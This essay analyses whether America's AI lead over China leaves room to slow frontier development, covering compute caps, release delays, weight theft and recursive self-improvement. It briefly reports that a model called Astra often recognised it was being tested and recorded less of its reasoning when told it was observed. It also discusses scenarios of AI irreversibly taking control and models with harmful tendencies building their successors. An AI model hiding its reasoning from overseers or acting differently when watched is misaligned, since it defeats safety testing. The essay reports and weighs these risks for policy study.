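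Even a share cap could keep shrinking the lead, because labs use compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. Suppose halving the compute also halved the pace of improvement at American labs, so that their methods became 1.7 times as efficient each year instead of three times. If Chinese labs' methods still became three times as efficient each year, American labs would lose another 2.4 months of lead every year. This is a pessimistic case, since Chinese labs get many of their methods from American ones and would have fewer to copy.

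Parrack's cap on development compute is the simplest of the proposals. If China came too close to catching up, the labs could move chips back from serving customers to building models.

AI Futures Project has worked out more of the details, in four options:

- A temporary pause, in which labs use all their compute to serve outside customers and none to improve models. The group sees this as a stopgap until better rules are ready.
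- Minimum shares, for example 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable.
- A rule that labs may use only older models in AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A limit on risk, with independent assessors estimating how dangerous each company's work is over a given period.

The minimum shares need further rules to work. The group would ban labs from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' conversations, because a lab could otherwise sell its compute to a friendly company that used it to generate training data and sold the data back. Safety research is also hard to tell from ordinary research, so the group would make labs publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A lab that secretly used this share to improve its models would then pay for the work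 and give its competitors the results. But publication would also give Chinese labs the results, and the group warns that labs might avoid their best methods in research they have to publish. It therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%.

OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development in 2025, so cutting that to the 5% left over by the 70% and 25% minimums would be a tenfold reduction. The group assumes that the published safety research would help capabilities about as much as another 5% of compute, which makes the effective cut fivefold. According to the table, a fivefold cut would shorten the lead by seven months. If American labs start with a 16:1 compute advantage, they would still be about five months ahead on compute alone, or about two and a half months ahead if distillation still halves the lead. If they start with 3.5:1, they would fall behind.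 The proposal is therefore much riskier than halving development compute, though the group wants the government to monitor capabilities and adjust the shares.

The group thinks that fixed shares slow labs at the wrong time, since most of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak. It prefers the limit on risk if assessors can apply it competently. In its example, which uses illustrative numbers, full-speed development carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control, and careful regulation cuts this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The limit would then allow each of three companies a risk of about 1% a month. The group also thinks that American pacing alone can provide at most a year or so of extra time, whereas an international agreement could provide many years.

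IFP is more cautious and wants the government only to prepare for pacing at this stage. It points out that the benefits of more advanced AI are also at stake, and that without preparation, a public backlash could bring cruder measures such as broad bans on data centres.

### Holding finished models back

A release delay doesn't slow development inside the lab, so by itself it doesn't reduce the lead in the best models that exist. It may increase that lead, because Chinese labs can't distil a model that no customer can use.

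ChinaTalk gives an example. Suppose Chinese labs gain about six months from distillation and other ways of following close behind, and American labs release every new model six months later than they otherwise would. The models that Chinese labs can learn from would then be about six months older, and the gap between the two countries' *released* models may hardly change. Since American labs would have better unreleased models, their true lead would have grown by about six months.

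That is close to the best case, because Chinese labs also make progress on their own compute, and a delay doesn't slow that progress. If they depend equally on released American models and their own work, a six-month delay sets them back three months. Their gap to the best unreleased American model grows from 6.5 to 9.5 months, while the gap between released models shrinks to 3.5 months. If Chinese labs gained nothing from American models, the gap to the best unreleased model would stay at 6.5 months, and the gap between released models would shrink to two weeks. These figures ignore the weeks or months for which American labs already hold models back.

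A delay would also be more reliable than the defences that labs use after release. According to ChinaTalk, which cites work by Qian, resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't fully prevent copying either. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved a lot when trained on the reconstructions. Neither method works on an unreleased model, though spies could steal it and employees could talk about how they made it.

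The most obvious cost of slowing down is lost revenue. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that while a lab holds a model back, rivals can release better ones and win its customers, investors and researchers. A rule that applied to all American labs would protect them from one another but not from Chinese competitors.

In the summer of 2026, the American government's unpredictable decisions about who could use Fable and Sol pushed some customers towards Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. In May, OpenRouter customers used the top American and top Chinese labs' models about equally. In June, their use of the American models rose by two-thirds and their use of the Chinese models tripled, so the Chinese share of the combined total rose from about half to nearly two-thirds.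 But Z.ai also released the popular GLM-5.2 in June, and OpenRouter customers can probably switch models more easily than a large company can.

The figures also measure text, not money. A task in Artificial Analysis's tests cost $2.75 on Fable, $0.95 on K3 and $0.04 on DeepSeek's best model. ChinaTalk adds that the revenue American labs lost wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese labs, partly because anybody can host an open-weight model. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for one of its models while another company offered the same model for $0.18. Many customers would also keep using the previous American model.

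Lost revenue can still affect the true lead, because labs use revenue to pay for chips. By the conversion formula, American labs would lose about two weeks of lead if a delay left them with 10% less compute, and a little over a month if it left them with 25% less. A six-month delay would therefore reduce their lead overall only if they lost a great deal of money or if alarmed investors stopped funding them.

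The loss of public knowledge is harder to quantify. Governments, outside researchers and companies that need to defend their computers learn much of what they know about AI from released models. In the example above, Chinese labs match a new American model 6.5 months after its release if there is no delay. If its release is delayed by six months, they match it 9.5 months after it was finished but only 3.5 months after its release. Dangerous capabilities spread later, but outsiders have less time to prepare between seeing them in an American model and finding them in a Chinese one that anyone can download. Labs could reduce this problem by giving defenders early access.

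Longer delays would also distort public measurements of the lead. Epoch AI dates models by their release, so it would report a shrinking American lead while the actual lead was growing. Politicians who believed the published figure might end the policy while it was working.

AI Futures Project's rule on older models would instead increase public knowledge. It would require labs to release a model to the public before using it for their own research, so outsiders would see what it could do before it helped build the next one.

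A delay also improves safety only if the tests reveal something. 80,000 Hours reports that when outside testers examined OpenAI's Astra, the model recognized about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. More months of the same tests might not have helped.

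### What safety rules and short delays cost

Most rules that American governments have adopted or seriously considered are much milder than a cap on compute. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in November 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. These mainly require large labs to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

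Alexander estimated the cost of testing models from the budgets of two non-profits that already do it. He put METR's at about $5 million a year and Apollo Research's at $15 million, and assumed OpenAI would need $25 million to do the same work. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion or more, so the tests would add about 0.1%. People at AI labs told him the true cost would be about ten times higher, or 1%, mostly because of complexity, staff and delay. He added another 1% for the next round of rules, which might include outside audits. The total of 2% would reduce a tenfold American advantage in compute to 9.8-fold.

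That uses up less than three days of the lead, by the conversion formula. Alexander also considers what would happen if he is wrong by a factor of ten and there are eventually ten such rules. If each rule raised costs by 10%, training would become 2.6 times as expensive, and American labs would lose about four months. He is right that the rules he looked at are cheap, but a long series of more expensive rules would add substantially to the cost of training.

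His estimate is weakest where it converts delay into money. A rule that costs almost nothing but makes a lab wait a month before training can use up as much as a month of the lead. Amodei has proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The financial cost might be similar to that of one of Alexander's 1% rules, but the wait could use up far more of the lead.

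Anthropic put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If all the leading American labs had paused pre-training for six weeks and had not improved their models in other ways during that time, the United States would have lost six weeks of its lead. The real loss would be smaller, because labs can use the time to run experiments and post-train the models they already have.

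But Anthropic acted alone, so the United States probably lost none of its lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is therefore a large part of any lead Anthropic has over its American rivals, but a much smaller part of the American lead over China.

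Alexander, who openly sympathises with the safety movement, thinks that people who worry about losing the race should worry more about chips. He cites IFP's projections for 2026, in which the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China if nobody smuggled chips, about ten times as much if smuggling continued as before, and only 1.7 times as much if Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips. If those ratios lasted long enough to apply to all the compute in use, smuggling would shorten the US lead by five months, and unrestricted smuggling and sales together would shorten it by about 13 months. The safety rules would shorten it by three days.

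## Could China overtake while American labs hold back?

If American labs slowed down, China could overtake them just by continuing to improve its models on the chips it has. It could also move faster by pooling its chips and researchers in one state project, stealing an American model, or discovering a much better way to train AI. Steady progress is the most likely route, and the one the United States has the best chance of noticing in time. Stealing a model could erase the lead in a day, though Chinese labs would still need chips to use it.

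### The case against slowing down

President Trump doesn't want to give up any of the lead. Rugaber (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, reports that on 29 September 2026 he promised never to "stifle" AI, which he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution, and said "we're leading by a lot". Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* adds that he expects a winner and a loser, with no "second place". He saw little point in cooperating with China while America was ahead, asking, "Why would I want to do anything?"

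Trump also thinks the danger is exaggerated. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he called it "a hoax" in a live phone call with Nvidia's Jensen Huang at a conference. According to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), he said winning would itself help address the risks. That could be true of hacking, if the leading country used its best models to repair the world's software first. It would not be true if that country couldn't control those models.

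David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, thinks the lead is small. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts," he says in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. He opposes restrictions for that reason, whereas Trump opposes them because he thinks America is far ahead.

In June 2026 Sacks was arguing against an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, though people now quote his line against pacing. When Amodei and Altman called for pacing in September, he told them to "go ahead", according to ANI's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. He said they set the frontier and needed nobody's permission to slow it. He suspected they really wanted rules to protect their position, and thought China "very unlikely" to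 join a global agreement. But a voluntary slowdown by the two leading labs would use up as many months of the US lead as a compulsory one, so his two statements are consistent only if he worries more about government control than about the lost time.

House Speaker Mike Johnson opposes a moratorium because, he says, "China will overlap us", and he would rather let the companies lead on safety. He predicts that the United States will lose the race if Congress rushes to regulate (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026).

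The serious argument behind these statements is that slowing down could be an irreversible mistake. The US government can't measure the gap to within a month or two, and Chinese labs may have better models than they release. If the government found out too late that China had drawn level, American labs would need months to train something better. And if the leader in AI can use its position to stay ahead for good, a country that slowed down too much might never recover. The weakness of this argument is that losing control of AI would also be irreversible. Anyone who wants to avoid irreversible mistakes therefore has to weigh both risks, and nobody has good estimates of either.

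Another objection is that only the United States would slow down. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a response opposing the employees' July letter, calls the letter's proposal "unilateral technological disarmament". It compares the proposal to the Paris climate agreement, in which, it says, America promised immediate cuts and China promised that its emissions would peak around 2030. The article argues that an AI agreement would slow "exactly one country: ours" because compliance would be even harder to check. Satellites can't detect a model improving, it says, and no inspectors could verify what companies do across China.

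That is a good reason not to rely on a promise from Beijing. It is a weaker objection to slowing down only as far as the American lead allows, because that plan already assumes that China continues at full speed. The United States would need to know how good Chinese models are, and it can download and test most of the best ones. Amodei accepts that checking is essential for a treaty. Kumari reports that he wants either strong verification or terms so limited that a country that cheated would gain no existential military advantage.

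Some people doubt that China would keep going and win if American labs slowed down. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the idea "complete BS". China has at least been willing to inconvenience its AI companies. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that in 2023 Chinese companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI. But that delay is weak evidence that Beijing would match an American slowdown, because most of the companies' compliance work since then has concerned political and social content, and a company can keep improving a model that it isn't allowed to release.

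### Steady progress on Chinese chips

China makes few chips of its own, and Chinese labs would improve more slowly if they could no longer rent chips or copy American models, but they would keep improving. ChinaTalk cites the think tank IAPS, which expects a Chinese model as good as Anthropic's Mythos in February 2027, about ten months after Mythos Preview came out. If American labs had dropped to half speed at that launch, they would still have made five months' worth of progress by then.

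If American labs worked at half speed, a 6.5-month lead over China would last 13 months if China kept its current pace, but less than nine if China sped up by a quarter. Both figures assume that China's progress doesn't depend on American progress.

More state support could produce such an acceleration, but money can't easily replace missing chips. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) explains that the shortage forces Chinese companies to choose between better models now and a supply chain that can withstand sanctions later. RAND still expects China to remain "at least a close second". From that position, China could overtake if American labs slowed down enough, so the forecast gives supporters of pacing only limited reassurance.

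### One national project

Beijing could get more out of its chips by concentrating them, and it has taken some steps in that direction. RAND describes state-backed laboratories, an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups, and a National Integrated Computing Network meant to pool capacity across public and private data centres. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, adds that the country's latest five-year plan centralises control over where companies build data centres.

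A full national project would go much further, and a rough calculation shows why that worries people. Chinese companies owned the equivalent of about 1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. If the state had taken two-thirds of them, as the AI Futures Project once imagined, and used them only to build models, the project would have had about 670,000. OpenAI had about 1.74 million and used about half for research and development. A cap that halved its development compute would have left it with about 435,000 for that work, fewer than the Chinese project.

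But that comparison holds both countries' compute at its level at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled again over the following year and China's doubled, OpenAI would have 1.74 million for development under the cap, and the Chinese project would have 1.33 million. American officials could also relax the cap once they noticed that China was gathering chips.

Seizing the chips would also disrupt ByteDance's and Alibaba's services and research, which now run on them. The chips come from different makers and need different software, and many of the best chips Chinese labs use are abroad. RAND credits private companies with most of China's AI growth and says the state has already wasted chips by allocating them badly. If the project's lab still got four times as much effective compute as China's best lab has now, it would gain about six months, according to the conversion formula, which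 is almost the whole American lead. The lab would then need time to run the experiments and train the models.

ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* treats full nationalisation as one of three possible futures. In the other two, Beijing either lets the labs carry on much as they do now or allows only approved organisations to use the most dangerous models. The discussion followed a July 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping strongly supported open-source AI, which suggests he wasn't planning to withhold the best models. He could change his mind if he came to see AI as a contest that China might win by surprise.

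### Stolen weights

If Claude Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion parameters, as scaling01 infers, and each takes one or two bytes, its weights would fit on one portable hard drive. A thief would get all the model's abilities without paying to train it. The thief could also remove its safeguards and record its full reasoning, so the defences against distillation would be useless.

A Chinese lab that stole an American model would have that model's capabilities, but not the chips to run millions of copies. Training a better model from scratch would still take as much compute as before, so the lab would have to improve the stolen one through post-training or use it to do research. How quickly it could overtake American labs depends on how much those methods can add. American labs now spend more on post-training than on pre-training, so they evidently think post-training can add a lot.

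If a model were stolen, American labs working at full speed could hope to surpass it within months. Working at half speed would double that time and make the theft more valuable. An early slowdown would reduce the risk of theft only if labs used the time to improve their security.

There is little public evidence about weight theft. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, list intellectual property theft as one reason the lead is fragile, but describe no case of a lab losing its weights. They and Amodei want better security at labs and data centres, though the embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would give more people employee-like access.

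### A breakthrough in methods

Chinese models were still about six months behind American ones nearly two years after DeepSeek's apparent breakthrough in January 2025, when its model R1 rivalled the best American models. According to 80,000 Hours, DeepSeek claimed to have trained R1 for just $6 million, and Nvidia then lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment.

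A future breakthrough could be bigger. In the growth example that converts compute into time, a 6.5-month lead equals 4.3 times as much effective compute. To catch up, a Chinese lab would need a method more than four times as efficient as its current ones and would have to keep American labs from copying it.

After a year of American pacing, China could catch up with a much smaller gain in efficiency. If Chinese labs depended on American progress as heavily as IFP's estimate implies, the US lead would be down to 3.5 months, and a method about 2.2 times as efficient would close it. If they made all their progress independently, the lead would be half a month, and an improvement of about 12% would be enough. Labs regularly find improvements of that size. A slowdown therefore makes the United States more vulnerable to unexpected advances, even while it still leads.

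The best protection against being overtaken is that Chinese labs tend to publish what they find, so American labs can adopt their methods within months and run them on more chips. But Beijing could end this openness. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that China's planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and that its standards body is drafting rules on how labs release open models.

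### Talent, electricity and data

Qian argues that China's many engineers, power stations and data wouldn't change much while American labs held back. She thinks the many people who expect these resources to speed China up mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities.

Qian cites a study that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them were still there, and people of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States. Qian is replying to optimists about China, who point to researchers who went home, such as Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. Chinese labs struggle to lure researchers back because the labs have fewer chips for experiments and pay roughly an eighth as much. Epoch's figures for junior researchers show a smaller pay gap,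 so the one-eighth figure may include shares or describe more senior people.

This is convincing for a year or two, since returning staff could transform few labs in that time, but it is weaker over several years. The study followed people who had already moved to America, and the future depends more on where today's students go. 80,000 Hours says that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and that more and more of them stay there to work. Qian herself mentions concern about America's immigration policy. A long cap on research compute would also make American labs less attractive to researchers, although they would probably still have more chips than their Chinese rivals.

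China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian points out that it generates less per person and that industry uses almost two-thirds of it, but her more important point is that power is useless for AI without advanced chips and memory. China has enough electricity to run a million H100s. Each draws about 700 watts, and even if cooling and the rest of the server doubled that, a million would need only 1.4 gigawatts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor.

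Electricity would become a bigger advantage for China if it learned to make AI chips in very large numbers, because a country with cheap power can tolerate inefficient chips. By then the United States might have too little power, or too few sites for data centres. The Associated Press describes American communities trying to block data centres and politicians from both parties backing away from them.

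*Data.* Chinese and American labs pre-train on largely the same, mostly Western, internet data, despite claims that surveillance and enormous internet companies give Chinese labs more to learn from. Qian notes that only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and that platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers. Chinese internet companies also have little reason to share data with one another. Post-training needs specialised data instead, and the Chinese industry that makes it is young.

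A young industry can mature in a few years, and the Chinese state could order companies to share. China's factories and vehicles might also produce valuable data for training robots. The popularity of Chinese open-weight models abroad gives their developers only limited help, because companies that run the models on their own machines don't have to send anything back.

Qian is answering people who fear that China will catch up during a limited slowdown, and for that case all three of her replies are probably right. They hold for Amodei's extra year or two, but they are much less reassuring about the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks necessary.

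### If the frontier isn't the whole contest

The best model may not decide which country gains most from AI. Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Mitre, of RAND, describe five races:

- to build the most capable AI
- to use AI in the armed forces and intelligence services
- to use it throughout the economy
- to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and models
- to cut corners on safety, which both countries should try to lose.

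Some analysts give the United States a narrow lead in AI software but think its position is far more precarious in physical AI and in spreading AI to other countries. China leads in industrial robots and has "dark factories" that run around the clock without human workers. It also offers poorer countries subsidised, "good enough" AI systems, while American companies concentrate on richer customers. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) likewise puts America ahead in software and China ahead in physical AI.

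Open-weight models have spread Chinese AI even among American allies. Homeland Security News Wire reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, launched as Japan's largest model and partly funded by the government, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model uses Alibaba's Qwen. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of an AI organisation based in Shanghai. Kumari cites Fortune figures showing that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in 2025. She also cites a measurement in which Chinese models could handle about 75% of a set of engineering tasks at around a fifth of the cost of American ones.

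If China leads in factories and exports, losing the lead in frontier AI too would leave the United States with little to offset those advantages. That lead is therefore worth more than it would be if America were strong everywhere, so opponents of pacing can reasonably ask for a larger safety margin.

If customers choose Chinese models because they are cheap and good enough, a few extra months of American lead won't win many of them back, but lower prices and more computing power for customers might. A cap on development could help with both, since labs could use the spare chips to serve more people. It would also give factories, hospitals and government offices more time to adopt existing models. A release delay would make it harder to win customers back, because it would keep new models from them.

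Having the most capable models matters more in hacking and war, where one side's advantage can directly harm the other. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*, from May 2026, Sacks says the real issue is Chinese and other foreign models gaining advanced hacking skills within about six months. He wants Americans to find and fix the holes in their software before then. Better American models would help them do that, so slowing model development would also make defense harder.

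Even in defence, a lead helps only if the government can use the technology in time. Kahl and Mitre complain that American security agencies buy slowly and get no early access to the newest models, while China has built close ties between its companies and its army. Trump has since begun to address the lack of early access with a June 2026 order under which companies may voluntarily share certain advanced models with the government before release. But if the Pentagon still takes a year to put a model to use, it gets little military benefit from a six-month lead.

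### Who benefits from the race story

American technology companies have helped persuade Washington that it is in a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Just after Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War".

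Some of the people who made this argument also profited from the policies it supported. Scale AI won a $249 million Defense Department contract in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay calling for a trillion-dollar build-out to beat China, then started a fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

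80,000 Hours adds that Huang has asked to sell China more Nvidia chips while warning that it is "nanoseconds" behind. Sacks pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's foreign sales even though he thinks every month counts. The New York Times found that he had held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while shaping policy; he says ethics officials approved. People who feared losing a race would normally want to sell the other side fewer chips, so these cases suggest that some officials and executives don't act on their own warnings.

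However, a claim can be true even if the person making it has a motive. Transformer accepts that some advocates sincerely believe in the danger, and China's models are only months behind. Supporters of pacing have interests too. Sacks says that Anthropic and OpenAI want to limit their legal liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic.

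Figures from interested parties such as Wang need checking. He told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, but RAND found in 2025 that private Chinese investment trailed American investment. Wang may have been counting something else. The idea of a race can also mislead people about what China wants. RAND says that Beijing talks about AI mostly as a way to develop industry and grow the economy, and less as a race to build a machine that matches human intelligence. Chinese labs could still build such a machine while pursuing those goals, and Beijing could later decide that it wants one.

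## Does automated AI research make a small lead decisive?

A six-month lead could become decisive if AI systems take over AI research and each new model speeds up work on the next. If discoveries get harder more quickly than AI speeds up the search, the same lead will matter less than it does today. Early evidence suggests that research is accelerating, with Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had until autumn 2025, mostly because of help from AI. But nobody has shown that AI could keep speeding up its own development without a growing supply of chips.

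### How AI research feeds on itself

A lab finishes a model and puts it to work on AI research. The model writes the code for experiments, runs them and suggests what to try next. The lab can then test more ideas each month, so it finds better training methods sooner. It uses those methods to train a better model, which does more of the research, and the cycle repeats. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI.

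In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. At one end, Anthropic has for years used models for dull jobs such as writing code that filters data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build another, with no human intervening or understanding what was happening. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and thinks AI can't do it yet but may be able to soon.

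Fist and Khan say AI research takes both software engineering and the "research taste" to know which experiments are worth trying. Models are clearly getting better at engineering quickly, but the evidence on taste is weaker. In one project, Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with about as much time managed 23%. But solving a single problem with a measurable score is much easier than deciding what a whole lab should work on.

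Even an excellent automated AI researcher needs chips, both to run each copy of the model and to run the experiments it designs. If a lab has ten times as many ideas but no more chips, it can't test them all at the old scale. It has to get better at choosing which ideas to test, or learn from smaller experiments.

Any step that AI doesn't speed up also limits how much faster the whole project can go. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it 12 times as fast. The whole project then goes only 1.85 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation non-profit METR, argues along these lines that a huge increase in code need not mean an equal increase in research, though some of his colleagues disagree.

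### What the feedback does to a six-month lead

Suppose each generation of models needs *d* times as much research as the one before, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Suppose each generation also makes research *s* times as fast. Each generation then takes *d*/*s* times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if *s* is larger than *d* and slows if *s* is smaller.

Suppose the first generation takes six months and each one doubles the speed of research. If every generation needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 4.5 months, the third 3.4 and the fourth 2.5. If every generation needs three times as much research, the second takes nine months and the third 13.5.

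The table shows how far behind a follower would be if it took exactly the same path six months later. The gap is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, counting 7 points per generation, which is how much scores have recently risen in six months.

| Months since the leader's feedback began | Gap if progress is steady | Gap if it accelerates | Gap if it slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
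| 12 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| 18 | 7 | 17 | 4 |
| 21 | 7 | 27 | 3 |

The follower is six months behind in every cell of the table. By month 21 of the accelerating case, even a one-month lead is worth 7 points, as much as a six-month lead at the start. The example can't run much longer, because generations would take no time after 24 months. A shortage of chips or something else would have to slow progress before then.

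### Two opposite conclusions

In the accelerating case, the leader must not slow down just before the feedback starts. If the leader holds back too long, its rival starts the feedback first, and a deficit of a few weeks can grow into a large gap in capability.

Others conclude that slowing down is most needed at this stage. The Institute for Progress considers a scenario in which advances as large as Claude Mythos, which greatly improved AI's hacking skills, arrive every week or even every day. Labs already struggle to control new models, and their monitoring could fall further behind. People would also oversee less of the research. If a model with harmful tendencies were in charge of building its successors, the danger might grow with each generation.

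On this view, the American advantage in compute also gives the best protection at this stage. Parrack points out that extra chips can run more automated researchers as well as more experiments.

The arithmetic partly reconciles the two views. Suppose the leader limits itself to today's speed while a follower, six months behind and with equal compute, goes through the full acceleration. The follower catches up about 21 months after the leader could have started accelerating. The leader reaches that point six months later than it would have at full speed. A six-month lead over an independent rival therefore allows six months of delay, just as it does when progress is steady.

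If automated research accelerates progress, delaying too long does more damage. A country with a six-month lead that delays by seven months ends up a month behind. Under steady progress, that month would put it about one point behind, but under accelerating progress the gap could be seven points. The argument for hurrying is therefore strongest for a country that, like the US, can't measure its lead to within a month or two. But the argument assumes that the rival has equal computing power, and China has less than the US.

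### How strong the feedback is now

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR used, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall range is wider, at 1.3 to 3 times the pace of the period from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

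METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. By that estimate, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives several reasons for caution. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. According to Infobae, METR adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look more impressive.

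Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing the evidence would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, competitors could copy the methods of automated research too, so secrecy protects part of the American lead.

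Anthropic had been more reserved in August, when it wrote in its public report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the confidential version gave a central estimate just below two and admitted that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless given such large uncertainty, but METR objected to the general impression, saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

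Anthropic has also set itself a threshold meant to give early warning of danger from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

As of August, Epoch AI's independent tests had found no recent speed-up on public benchmarks, the Institute for Progress notes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains that these tests miss the speed-up because they don't include the models Anthropic has not released. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. From the public models alone, one can argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace has otherwise stayed the same, but that is hard to maintain once the unreleased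 models are included.

If labs are keeping more of their progress to themselves, comparisons of released models increasingly understate the American lead. Suppose the American frontier is moving at 1.4 times its old speed, which is METR's figure with other labs included, and Chinese labs are still moving at their old speed. In a year, the lead would grow by nearly five months of progress at the old speed. At 1.9 times, it would grow by almost 11 months. Both figures assume that Chinese labs get no speed-up, which is doubtful because they also have good coding models and can use released American ones.

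Employees themselves report much larger gains. In informal polls, staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. So far AI mostly works as an assistant, and McCandlish reads METR's report as concluding that it can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

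METR's result shows that AI is speeding up research, but not that the feedback could sustain itself. Anthropic's compute kept growing at about its usual rate throughout the year, and some of that growth probably made up for discoveries getting harder. If the feedback were self-sustaining, research would keep accelerating even if the lab stopped adding chips, but no lab has tried stopping.

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times during the work and isn't confident in this conclusion. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028. A simple METR forecast has AI doing over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Fist and Khan point out that even then, progress might only continue at its present rate because of scarce compute or diminishing returns.

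### Limiting this stage alone

Amodei's speed limit, from November 2026, would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to develop its successor. A government agency could lengthen the wait, and the lab could continue research with its older models in the meantime. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which it may extend, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

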